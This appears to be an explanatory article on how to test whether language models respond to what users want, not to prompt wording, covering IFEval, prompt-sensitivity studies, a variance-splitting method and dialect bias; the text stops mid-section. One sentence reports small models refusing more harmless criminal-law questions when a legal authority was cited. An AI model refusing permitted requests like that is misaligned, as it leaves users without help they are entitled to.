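# Separating Wording from User Intent in Test Prompts for Language Models

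## Intent and wording in a test prompt

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and a prompt is the text that a user gives it. A prompt's intent is what the user wants from the response, including every requirement the response must meet. The prompt's wording is its words, grammar, order, tone, dialect and layout. People who test language models usually want to know whether a model can satisfy the intent, but they have to express that intent in some wording, and most tests have used just one wording per task.

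Take an everyday case. Someone has a long report and wants a summary of at most 100 words for a colleague. They could type any of these:

- Summarize the report below for a colleague in at most 100 words.
- Could you write a summary of the report below? It's for a colleague, and it can't go over 100 words.
- need a summary of the report below for a colleague, 100 words max
- Task: summary of the report below. Reader: a colleague. Length: no more than 100 words.

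A summary that satisfies one of these four prompts satisfies the other three. The prompts are variants, which means they express the same intent in different wording.

Suppose a tester uses only the prompt that begins "Summarize", and two models both return a good 90-word summary. Model A would have done so with any of the four prompts. Model B was trained on thousands of requests that ended "in at most 100 words", and it writes 180 words when the limit is worded "100 words max". The tester would score the two models equally, and testing them on more reports wouldn't separate them if every prompt used the same phrasing. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about tests that state each requirement through one fixed template, because the score then combines how well a model meets the requirement with how well it handles that template.

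Model B is invented, but a real model has behaved similarly. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a trained model answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with a similar grammatical pattern. To see how this could happen, the team further trained the OLMo-2 models on artificial data in which each subject area always came with one sentence pattern. The largest model then completed facts correctly 94% of the time in the pattern it had trained on. It still did so 93% of the time when the team swapped in antonyms, so that the prompt no longer asked for the fact. With a pattern from a different subject area, accuracy fell to 40%.

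The Paris example is more dramatic than the typical result, since the same model was right on only 13% of nonsense prompts. The team also designed the training data to encourage the shortcut. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to react to a sentence pattern. It is less clear how often models in ordinary use do this, though Shaib and colleagues also found signs of it in GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick.

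### How testers mark a response

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a fixed way of scoring the responses, so that testers can compare models. Some benchmarks test knowledge or mathematics. Others test instruction following, which is the ability to do what a prompt asks, including any limits it sets on length, format and content.

A checker is a program that uses fixed rules to decide whether a response meets a requirement. In the summary example, a checker can count the words, but it can't tell whether the text is a summary or suits a colleague, so a 90-word poem would pass. The tester needs a human reader or an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's response, to judge those qualities. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, LLM judges came into use as test questions became open-ended.

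How the model picks its words also matters. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Under sampling, the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token. Researchers choose between the two to fit the test. For example, *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) reports greedy decoding for an instruction-following benchmark and sampling at temperature 0.7 for a writing benchmark.

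With sampling, the same prompt can produce 96 words on one run and 104 on the next. A tester who runs each wording once can easily mistake this sampling noise for an effect of the wording. Greedy decoding removes most of the noise, but it shows only one of the responses the model might give.

### IFEval

Much of the work on wording and instruction following builds on IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google and Yale released in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). They limited it to requirements that code can verify because human marking was slow and hard to reproduce, and the accuracy of LLM marking depended on the model used as the judge. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) gives much the same reason for using IFEval instead of a judge.

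IFEval has 25 types of requirement, such as using at least a given number of words, avoiding commas, staying in lowercase, or ending with an exact phrase. Each of its 541 prompts attaches one or more of these to a task such as writing a blog post or a riddle. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) counts 834 requirements in all. Responses can be scored by prompt or by requirement. One model in that paper met every requirement in 380 of the 541 prompts (70.2%) and met 647 of the 834 individual requirements (77.6%). The prompt score is lower because missing one requirement fails the whole prompt.

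Even rules this simple have edge cases. If a prompt requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the formatting symbols prevent an exact match. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the checker also tests the response with bold and italic marks removed, and with the first or last line removed in case it is only a pleasantry. The loose score can wrongly pass an answer that is too long, because removing a line may bring it within the limit.

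Zhou and colleagues wrote that if they had only appended stock sentences to each task, nobody could tell whether a model follows an instruction or is "simply good at following a certain phrasing" of it. They started with stock requirements appended to tasks, then used language models to flag illogical combinations for removal and to rephrase each prompt, and edited the results by hand. As a result, the phrasing varies across the set. One prompt is for a blog post "using less than 300 words", and another is for advertising copy of "at most 150 words".

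But each prompt exists in only one wording. If a model passes the blog post prompt and fails the advertisement prompt, the cause could be the topic, the limit or the phrasing, since all three differ. Mixing phrasings across the set makes the overall score less likely to depend on one lucky phrase, but it doesn't measure the effect of phrasing.

In 2023, GPT-4 met every requirement in 76.9% of IFEval's prompts under strict marking. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 95.9% for GPT-5 on the original prompts, and also presents altered versions of them.

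Part of the rise may come from training on the test's own material. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built a second benchmark, IFBench, from 58 new types of requirement, and concluded that most models overfit IFEval's 25. *STAIF* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 87.8% on IFEval and 38.7% on IFBench. Some of that gap must come from difficulty, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included hard requirements, such as writing two statements for every question. IFBench also changes what the user wants, so a low score there suggests that models rely on familiar material in general, but doesn't measure the effect of wording.

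### How wording became a measurement problem

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 did much to make testers measure the effects of wording rather than treat it as a nuisance. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) examined layout, the most trivial part of wording. It used a small grammar to generate equivalent formats for a prompt, varying details such as the punctuation after the label "Passage" or whether the label is in capitals. On one task, the choice of format changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by 76 percentage points. That figure was widely quoted, but it is the extreme. Across 53 tasks and several models, the median difference between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, which is still enough to reorder models that score close together. The median is probably an underestimate, since it comes from only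 ten formats per task.

In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues studied wording rather than layout. They collected some 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions and compared 20 models on them. One task was to give a word that excludes a given letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instruction lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. A tester could reasonably have chosen either verb, and the choice would have changed which model looked better. Mizrahi and colleagues argued that testers should routinely score models over many phrasings.

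Both studies mostly looked at average scores over a whole task. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that averages can hide the effect of wording. A model that scores 50% with each of two wordings looks steady, but it may have solved opposite halves of the test. ProSA therefore measures sensitivity item by item. It separates the "instance", which is the specific thing required, from the "prompt", which is one way of expressing it. This is close to the distinction between intent and wording. ProSA gives the model each item in 12 wordings and calculates the share of wording pairs in which one succeeds and the other fails. If 11 of the 12 wordings succeed, for instance, 11 of the 66 pairs disagree and the item scores 0.17.

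On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4o averaged 0.15, which means that for a typical problem, there was about a 15% chance that one of two randomly chosen wordings produced working code and the other didn't. Some of the 12 prompts changed more than wording in the narrow sense. They gave the model a role to play or added a requirement about the output, and an added requirement arguably changes the intent.

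Newer models have replaced every model in these three studies, so the studies' numbers are not valid estimates for a model released in 2026.

### The steps of an intent-controlled test

To measure the effect of wording, a tester has to keep the intent constant. The tester starts with an intent specification, a written or structured statement of what the user wants. For the running example, it would list the source (the report), the product (a summary), the reader (a colleague) and the limit (100 words or fewer). It also helps to note what the user leaves open. The example doesn't specify a tone, so a chatty summary and a stiff one can both pass. Roughly, two prompts share an intent when the same responses would satisfy both.

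The tester then produces the wordings, either by rewriting an existing prompt or by writing new ones from the specification. People or a language model can do either job. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) took 11,469 questions from two question-answering collections and instructed language models to write nine rewordings of each that kept the same information need.

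The tester must next check every wording against the intent and discard any that add, drop or change a requirement. "A summary of about 100 words" has to go because it allows 105. Such changes are easy to miss. Razavi and colleagues filtered their rewordings, but one of their examples of sensitivity still changes what is asked. The original question was "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?", and the expected answer is Khartoum. The reworded version asks at which "geographical location" the rivers meet. The model answered "Sudan's confluence", which the researchers counted as a failure. The answer is poor, but the new question no longer asks for a city, so the rewording is at least partly responsible.

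When collecting responses, the tester keeps the report, the model and its settings the same for every wording, and runs each wording several times if using sampling.

The same marking rule then has to apply to all the responses. A program can check the word limit, and a person or an LLM judge can mark the rest. Zhan and colleagues note that a model can look more sensitive to its prompts than it is if the marking fails to recognize valid responses.

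The last step is to compare the results across wordings. Suppose the tester runs each of the four summary prompts ten times, and the model keeps to the limit in 10, 10, 9 and 4 of the runs. The wording gap, the difference between the best and worst scores over a declared set of wordings, is 60 percentage points. Sampling noise could easily explain the difference between 10 and 9, but it is much less likely to explain the 4.

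The tester hopes to find invariance, meaning that the response stays the same in the ways the tester cares about when only the wording changes. The summaries can differ as long as each one fulfills the user's intent. But invariance alone is too easy to achieve, since a model that returned the same 60 words to every prompt would meet the length limit in all four wordings. A careful tester therefore also checks for intent sensitivity by changing the intent while keeping the wording close, for example by replacing "at most 100 words" with "at least 300 words", and seeing whether the response changes to match. The model that always returns the same 60 words would fail this second test.

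## Defining shared intent and dividing the variation in responses

A model may answer the same prompt differently on every run, so testing whether it responds consistently when only the wording changes requires deciding what counts as the same response. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026), which appeared at ICML, proposes a definition that allows for this variation and a way to measure how closely a model meets it.

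Their definition compares response distributions, which list every response a model might give to a prompt and the probability of each. A model that answers "yes" on 70% of runs and "no" on 30% has one fixed distribution, even though its answers vary.

### Consistency and sensitivity

Write τ(p) for the intent behind a prompt p, and π(· | p) for the model's response distribution when it receives p. Kunievsky and Evans say that a model understands intent if two conditions hold for every pair of prompts p and q:

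- Consistency: if τ(p) = τ(q), then π(· | p) = π(· | q).
- Sensitivity: if τ(p) ≠ τ(q), then π(· | p) ≠ π(· | q).

The plain-language summary of *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* gives the example of two travelers at an airport. One asks for the fastest way to Terminal B, and the other says their flight is boarding and asks for a shortcut there. They want the same thing, so the model should give each possible answer with the same probability to both. A traveler who asks how crowded Terminal B is wants something else and should get different answers.

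Neither condition is enough alone. A model that returns the same 60 words to every prompt is perfectly consistent, but its responses don't depend on intent. A program that converts the exact characters of a prompt into a number would give different responses to different intents, but adding a comma would also change its response.

Kunievsky and Evans expect real models to break the consistency condition because, in the text they learn from, people's tone and word choice vary with their mood, personality and habits. A model can therefore learn to answer a casual question differently from a formal one, even when both users want the same thing.

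### Judging prompts and valuing responses

Taken literally, the consistency condition is too strict. A model might answer "How much is 1+2?" with either "3" or "three". If rewording the question makes "three" slightly more likely, the distribution of answers has changed and the model fails the condition, though no user would care. Comparing distributions of long texts, such as driving itineraries from Boston to Miami, would also take a huge number of samples.

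Kunievsky and Evans therefore define a relaxed version, sufficient intent comprehension. It relies on an evaluator, who decides which prompts share an intent, and a value function V, which turns each response into a number. The same two conditions apply, but to the distribution of these values. If V assigns the number 3 to both "3" and "three", switching between these responses no longer matters.

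For the 100-word summary, V could be the number of words, or it could be 1 for a summary within the limit and 0 for a longer one. If a model writes 70 words for one prompt and 95 for another, its responses differ under the first definition but not the second. Any claim that a model understands intent therefore depends on someone's choice of V and their judgment of which prompts share an intent.

When V comes from an LLM judge, the choice of judge can matter a great deal. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used three judges to grade responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's estimated average.

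Even the relaxed definition requires two prompts to produce exactly equal distributions of values, which almost never happens. In practice, a tester can allow a tolerance, ε (epsilon). Two prompts with the same intent pass if their value distributions are within ε of each other on a chosen measure, such as the difference between their averages.

The tolerance also limits how much of the variation can come from wording. Suppose a tester rescales the values so that their overall standard deviation is 1, and the average responses to any two wordings of an intent differ by at most ε. The variance of a set of numbers equals half the average squared difference between two numbers picked from it at random. The squared difference between the averages for two wordings is at most ε², so wording accounts for at most ε²/2 of the total variance, or 2% when ε = 0.2.

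Sensitivity also needs a margin. If any difference between two distributions counts, a model could pass even when its responses barely change with what the user wants.

### Splitting the variance

Kunievsky and Evans then measure degrees of success rather than a pass or a fail. They collect repeated responses to several wordings of several intents, turn each response into a value v, and split the variance of v into three parts. With I for the intent, p for the prompt and E for an average, the split is:

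Var(v) = Var(E(v | I)) + E(Var(E(v | p) | I)) + E(Var(v | p))

- The intent part, Var(E(v | I)), is the variance between the average responses to different intents.
- The wording part, E(Var(E(v | p) | I)), is the variance between the average responses to different wordings of one intent, averaged over the intents.
- The residual part, E(Var(v | p)), is the variance between repeated responses to an identical prompt.

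Dividing each part by the total gives three shares that add up to one. The paper calls them Intent Sensitivity, Articulation Sensitivity and Model Uncertainty. It also labels them as R² values, a standard measure of explained variation, but the R² values those labels refer to add up to more than one, so anyone repeating the calculation should use the variance terms.

Some of the residual share is sampling noise that depends on the temperature, and some occurs because the model has no firm answer. Some is variation that the task calls for, since a user who asks for a random joke presumably wants a different one each time.

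Splitting variance in this way is older than language models. Messing's version also includes judges and temperature settings, and builds on generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972.

Suppose there are two intents, each with two wordings. Every prompt gets many responses, and the responses to each prompt have a variance of 1.

| | Average response, wording 1 | Average response, wording 2 | Average for the intent |
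|---|---|---|---|
| Intent A | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Intent B | 20 | 22 | 21 |

The overall average is 16. Each intent's average differs from it by 5, so the intent part is 5² = 25. Each wording's average differs from its intent's average by 1, so the wording part is 1² = 1. The residual part is also 1. The total is 27, and intent explains 25/27, or 92.6%, of the variation.

Suppose the tester had instead picked an intent B for which the model's averages are 30 and 32. The intent averages are then 11 and 31, each 10 away from the overall average of 21, and the intent part rises to 100. The table shows the resulting shares and those for an intent B much closer to A.

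| Averages for intent B | Intent share | Wording share | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 14 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 20 and 22 | 92.6% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 30 and 32 | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Rewording a prompt moves the average response by 2 in every row, so the model is equally sensitive to wording throughout. Its wording share nevertheless ranges from 1% to 33%, depending on which intents the tester sampled. A tester could make almost any model look good by choosing intents with very different answers, such as the calories in a grape and in a wedding cake.

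Using the same intents for every model removes that problem, but the shares can still mislead because each model's wording effect is divided by that model's own total variance. One of Kunievsky and Evans's questions asks how many 10-foot trucks a user should rent to move 150, 500 or 1,000 boxes. The wording share was similar for the smallest LLaMA model (3.7%) and the largest (2.3%), but the small model's answers varied far more overall. Multiplying each share by the model's total variance and taking the square root gives the wording effect as a standard deviation, which was about 43 trucks for the small model and about a quarter of a truck for the large one. It would help if testers also reported the effect in the units of the answer, such as trucks, dollars or words.

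The measured effect of wording also depends on which wordings a tester uses. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in several ways. Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by about 0.4 points on average, while the most damaging changes to individual words, such as typos and spacing errors, lowered it by 6.5. A tester who sampled only paraphrases would conclude that wording hardly affects this model's accuracy.

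Messing similarly warns that his method's recommendations depend on which prompts and judges a tester includes. He found that prompt wording explained only 2.7% of the variance on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. That figure describes uncertainty about the benchmark's average score, while Kunievsky and Evans's wording share describes variation between single responses, so the two aren't comparable.

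### Separating wording from sampling noise

Dividing the variation requires several responses to each prompt, because the effect of wording can't be distinguished from sampling noise with only one. Romanou and colleagues divided the variance in whether answers were correct into a part for the difficulty of each question and a part for the changes to its wording. They found that the changes could account for up to half of a model's variance. They ran each prompt only once, so they describe the wording part as an upper bound that may include sampling noise.

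*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares the effect of wording with sampling noise. Four models answered questions from three benchmarks in seven equivalent wordings, with five samples per wording at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness in 6.6% of comparisons within a wording and 17.2% of comparisons between wordings. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for disagreement. Wording therefore has an effect beyond sampling noise, but the noise is large enough to inflate any estimate of that effect that includes it.

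Repeated runs don't remove the problem completely, because an average of a few responses is still noisy. If the variance within a prompt is 1, noise adds about 0.5 to the apparent variance between prompts when the tester averages two responses, and 0.04 when the tester averages 25. Kunievsky and Evans correct for this with a statistical model that estimates all three parts together and pulls the noisiest averages toward the overall average.

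### The experiment

Kunievsky and Evans needed questions with a range of plausible answers, since a model that always gives the same answer has no variance to divide. They had GPT-4.1 write 24 estimation questions in each of five domains: transportation, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Each question has a blank that takes 12 values, and each value defines a separate intent. One question asks for the grams of fiber in a serving of some food, and the values include black beans, oatmeal and avocado.

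GPT-4.1 reworded each question by translating it through two other languages and back into English. Translation was chosen because translators aim to keep the meaning while replacing all the words. At least one of the two languages was Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, which tend to produce larger changes because they are distant from English. GPT-4.1 then checked that each result had the same meaning and the same speaker as the original. From 500 rewordings of each question, software selected the 10 whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) were furthest apart.

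The team tested five models on every combination of value and wording: LLaMA models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion. They collected 25 responses to each prompt at temperature 1. The value function was the number in the response, which GPT-4.1-mini extracted. If a response gave a range, they used its midpoint. They discarded responses without a clear number and removed extreme outliers. The whole experiment produced about 1.77 million responses.

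Intent accounted for about 20% of the variance in the two smaller LLaMA models and about 50% in the other three. The small models' variance was mostly residual because they gave widely scattered answers to identical prompts. On a question about how many bicycles cross a bridge per hour at various times, the 3-billion-parameter model's variance was 3% intent, 4% wording and 93% residual, and its answers for mornings and weekends were nearly indistinguishable. The 70-billion-parameter model did far better on a question about daily waiting times for things like buses and medical appointments, where its variance was 76% intent, 14% wording and 9% residual.

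Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and both of the weak models were LLaMAs, so differences in training could be responsible, as Kunievsky and Evans suggest. They claim the link with size only for these five models, all of which are far behind the leading models of late 2026.

The larger models also reacted more to wording. Kunievsky and Evans divide the intent part by the sum of the intent and wording parts, leaving out the residual. In the worked example, that fraction is 25/26, or 96%. The two small LLaMA models had higher fractions than the larger models, which the researchers take as a sign that the larger models overfit to surface details of the text. The larger models still scored higher on the overall index, the harmonic mean of this fraction and the intent share, because the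 small models had such low intent shares.

The effect of wording was strongest in social planning. One question asked how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends coordinating events. Wording explained 69% of the variance in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's answers. Some wordings produced answers of around 40 hours, others 60 to 80, and others often more than 100.

The wording share measures the effect of wording only to the extent that the rewordings kept the intent. Two people each checked 200 rewordings and judged that 95% and 91% of them did. But they rarely agreed on which ones had failed, and both rejected only 3 of the 25 that at least one of them rejected. The published samples include some changes in meaning, such as "warehouse workers" becoming "warehouse operators" and "crates of apples" becoming boxes. Choosing the rewordings that are furthest apart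 may favor such cases, since a change in meaning also increases the distance. Part of the wording share therefore probably comes from models responding reasonably to a slightly different question.

The size of that share is uncertain. It averages 16% across the five models in one check of the results and 27% in another, although both checks use the same type of statistical model. The intent share is about 39% in both.

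Kunievsky and Evans also adapted the method to responses that fall into categories. Variance has no natural meaning for these responses, so they use entropy, which measures how unpredictable the category is. Suppose a model approves half of all loan applications. If it approves one applicant and rejects another however the prompt is worded, intent explains all the entropy. If it approves both under one wording and rejects both under another, wording explains all of it.

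They tried this on two banking tasks, approving loans and rating credit risk from 1 to 5, with 12 invented applicants and 10 wordings for each task. The small LLaMA models' decisions were again mostly unpredictable, while the Gemma models' decisions depended mainly on the applicant's details. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model's decisions also depended strongly on the applicant, but some wordings noticeably shifted its decisions about the same person.

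### What the measure can miss

The variance shares test less than the definition requires, because the definition compares whole distributions while the wording share compares only averages. Suppose one wording of the summary request always produces 90 words, and another produces 60 words half the time and 120 the other half. Both average 90, so the wording share of the word count is zero. But half the summaries from the second wording exceed the 100-word limit. A tester who set V to 1 for a summary within the limit and 0 otherwise would detect the difference. Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge that they use only means and variances, and defend this as a compromise between complexity and practicality.

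The intent share also doesn't measure correctness. In the worked example, suppose the right answers are 11 for intent A and 21 for intent B. A model that averages 31 for B is badly wrong, but it has a higher intent share than the model that gets B right, because exaggerating the differences between intents raises the share.

Kunievsky and Evans reply that they mean to complement accuracy tests, not replace them. They imagine a model trained only on economic data up to 2020 and asked about 2023. If it gives the same outdated answer to every wording, they argue, it has understood the question but lacks the facts. That seems right, and it is a good reason to report accuracy separately.

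They also show that a tester can build correctness into V by scoring right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. The intent share then measures how concentrated the model's errors are in certain intents, so a high share means that some requests are harder for the model than others. If the model answers everything correctly, there is no variance to divide.

Under the definition, unlike questions can also share an intent, though few people would describe them that way. In an example from Kunievsky and Evans, one user asks whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Another user has drawn a number between -1 and 1 and asks whether it is positive, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Both questions call for a 1 half the time and a 0 half the time, so the definition gives them the same intent.

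The researchers accept this result because they use "intent" to mean what the user wants the model to say. The sensitivity condition also makes the result hard to avoid. If the coin and the number were separate intents, a model would have to answer them with different distributions, and at least one of those would be wrong. The same is true of the number of days in a week and the number of colors in a rainbow. The rougher test of whether the same responses would satisfy both prompts also treats such pairs as sharing an intent.

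A model's intent share depends partly on how far apart the right answers to different intents are. One question in the experiment asks for the average body mass index of various groups, including adults and middle-aged adults. A perfect model would give nearly the same figure for both, which would lower its intent share.

Kunievsky and Evans also write that two prompts share an intent if they reliably get the same distribution of responses from the model. Read literally, this definition would mean that no model could fail a consistency test, because any two prompts that got different distributions would have different intents. The experiment avoids this circularity by using the translations and checks, not the tested models' responses, to determine which prompts share an intent.

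A model can also get a high intent share by responding only to keywords. The translators had to leave the blank in each question unchanged, so the name of the food appears in all ten wordings of the fiber question. A program that finds the name, looks up a number for it and ignores the rest of the prompt would return the same number for every wording and a different number for each food. Its intent share would be 100%, even if its numbers were for calories instead of fiber.

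Kunievsky and Evans argue that changing one key element in an otherwise fixed question makes the test stricter, because it removes other clues to the intent. This detects a model that relies on tone or sentence structure, but not a program that looks only for the name of the food, because that name is the element being changed. In an appendix, they suggest changing a single word to reverse the request's meaning, for example by adding a negation, and dividing the entropy of the answers instead of the variance. The program would then give the same answer to the original and reversed requests.

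## When a small change of wording changes what is wanted

An intent-controlled test only works if the tester can change a prompt's wording without changing what the user wants. But a model usually has little information about a user apart from the prompt, so the wording is its main evidence of what the user wants. A change that looks superficial can alter that evidence, and then a different response may be right.

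The philosopher H. P. Grice thought that people in conversation generally cooperate by following four maxims. The encyclopedia article *Conversational Implicature* lists them as Quantity (give as much information as needed and no more), Quality (be truthful), Relation (be relevant) and Manner (be clear, brief and orderly). When someone's literal words seem to break a maxim, the listener looks for a further meaning that would explain them, which Grice called an implicature. Suppose a user writes, "This summary is 300 words long and my colleague has one minute." The user hasn't asked for anything, but the remark would be pointless unless they wanted a shorter summary.

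Speech-act theory, which J. L. Austin and John Searle developed, holds that a sentence's grammar doesn't settle what a speaker is doing with it. "Could you summarize this?" is a question about ability, but people use it to make a request. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature*, someone asked "How do you feel?" replies "How do I look?" to convey that he feels terrible.

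Grice's theory is also somewhat reassuring for testers. According to an introduction to Grice on the website Brewminate, most implicatures come from the content of a remark, so they survive rewording. The exceptions come mainly from the maxim of Manner. For example, if a user asks for "something resembling a summary", a reader will wonder why they didn't just ask for a summary.

### Four kinds of wording difference

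Whether the response should change depends on what the new wording adds to the evidence. It helps to separate four kinds of difference.

| Kind of difference | One wording | Another wording |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral substitution | "at most 100 words" | "no more than 100 words" |
| Sign of who is speaking | "my boss keeps asking for it" | "my boss keep asking for it" |
| Change of force | "Could you keep it to 100 words?" | "You must keep it to 100 words." |
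| Added or dropped information | "for a colleague" | "for a colleague who has read the report" |

When a change of wording doesn't change what the user wants, the model's response shouldn't change either. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) sets a similar ideal, that models should handle such changes about as well as people do. Some models come fairly close on some tasks. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) examined models' preferences among countries and found that rewording the questions produced a statistically significant shift in 10% of comparisons, compared with 37% for changing the deployment context.

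Added or dropped information usually should change the response. For example, if a prompt adds that the reader is a colleague who has read the report, the response should remind them of its conclusions more than introduce it. Cases where the extra information isn't a requirement are harder. In Kunievsky and Evans's example, two travelers supposedly share an intent, although only one mentions that their flight is boarding. The fastest route to Terminal B is the same for both, but a helpful reply to the hurried traveler might also suggest calling the airline.

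A model can also react to added information in the wrong direction. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more harmless questions about criminal law when the prompt invoked a legal authority, even though people who work in a court have better reasons than most to ask about crimes.

Making a request more or less forceful sometimes changes what the user wants. When a user asks for a summary of a report, "could you" and "you must" differ in politeness, but either way the user wants no more than 100 words. "Ideally 100 words" turns the limit into a preference. If the user also wants all twelve of the report's findings, a model could reasonably exceed the preferred length to fit them in, but it should cut detail to meet a strict limit. A tester can therefore replace "you must" with "could you" in most prompts, but not with "ideally".

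*Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) replaced "must" and "have to" with weaker expressions such as "recommend" and "suggest", and asked models whether each sentence described an obligation. Models classified far fewer of the weaker versions as obligations, even when the situation involved a clear duty. Part of that drop is reasonable, since a recommendation is weaker than an order, but a person who has borrowed money has a duty to repay it whichever verb the sentence uses.

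Literal words are sometimes a poor guide to what a speaker means. Under taarof, an Iranian code of politeness, a person may refuse an offer they intend to accept. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which leading models fell more than 40% short of native speakers in situations that call for taarof. It also warns against generalizing about how a user's politeness affects a model's performance, because the effect varies with language and culture.

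### Adapting to the speaker

Dialect, spelling and vocabulary are evidence about the person writing, even though they don't state a requirement. Someone who asks about "myocardial infarction" can probably follow a more technical answer than someone who asks about a "heart attack", and a user who writes "colour" may prefer a reply in British spelling. A model that ignored all these signs would be less helpful than a considerate person, who would adjust to them.

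But the same signs can lead a model to give some users worse answers. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and found more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the same questions in Standard American English. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models gave less accurate answers to users with less education or weaker English. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), models that judged people only by how they spoke suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English and were more likely to recommend convicting them of crimes.

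These two positions mostly concern different parts of a response, so they conflict less than they seem to. Adapting the spelling, vocabulary or depth of explanation can help a user, but the accuracy of the answer and the willingness to help should be the same for everyone. Technical vocabulary is decent evidence that a user knows the subject, but dialect mostly reflects where and among whom a person learned to speak, so a model shouldn't simplify an explanation because of a user's dialect.

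A tester can't tell from the dialect of a request whether the model should reply in that dialect. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans. They tended to want mainstream English by default in formal settings, were more interested in African American English in informal ones, and wanted to make the choice themselves.

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Answering in the User's Variety* that giving everyone the same style of reply doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. They had native speakers put 287 requests into six varieties of English, keeping the content fixed, and measured how far the replies moved toward the user's variety. On their scale, 0 means no movement and 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did. Five deployed chatbots scored 0.09 to 0.21 for British spelling but at most 0.009 for African American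 English.

Kou and colleagues also examined preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. In all ten series of open models, this training favored matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish (colloquial Singapore English), after they adjusted for how likely each reply was beforehand. A tester who looked only at the replies, which are mostly in standard English, would miss this. The finding is tentative because they chose that analysis after registering their plans, and their planned analysis showed a clear difference in only two of the ten series.

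### The pragmatic objection

If phrasing is always evidence of who is writing and why, an ideal reader would adjust slightly to every rewording. A tester who demands identical responses would then penalize models for good inference, so the whole method might seem mistaken.

One reply is that the relaxed consistency condition doesn't require identical responses. If the tester values only whether a summary stays within 100 words, a model can answer a casual prompt casually. The objection then matters only when the wording gives evidence about the property the tester values, and a casual tone is no evidence that the user will accept 150 words.

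Medical advice is a harder case, since a doctor might learn something about the patient from a frightened tone. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore use doctors' judgments as the reference. GPT-4o rewrote descriptions of patients to swap or remove their gender, or to make the tone more colorful or more uncertain. Doctors and five models then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed an in-person visit, or needed a test or referral. No doctor saw two versions of the same case.

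On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority decision 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the cases were rewritten in a colorful tone. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority decision was the same before and after rewriting. On these cases, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 points across the four types of rewriting, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and MedGemma-27B's by 1.3.

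The physicians' accuracy barely changed on these cases, but that means little because the researchers selected cases where the physicians were stable. The models' drop in accuracy is more informative. Doctors reached the same decision despite the change of tone, so it is hard to defend the models' changed answers as good inference. Some could still be defensible, since two descriptions can differ medically and still lead to the same yes-or-no decision, as Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge.

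Where people's judgment is reliable, using it as the reference is the best answer to the objection, but it takes a lot of work. This study needed 7,356 physician annotations to cover three yes-or-no decisions.

### Keeping the words and changing the meaning

To check intent sensitivity, testers keep most of the words and change what they mean.

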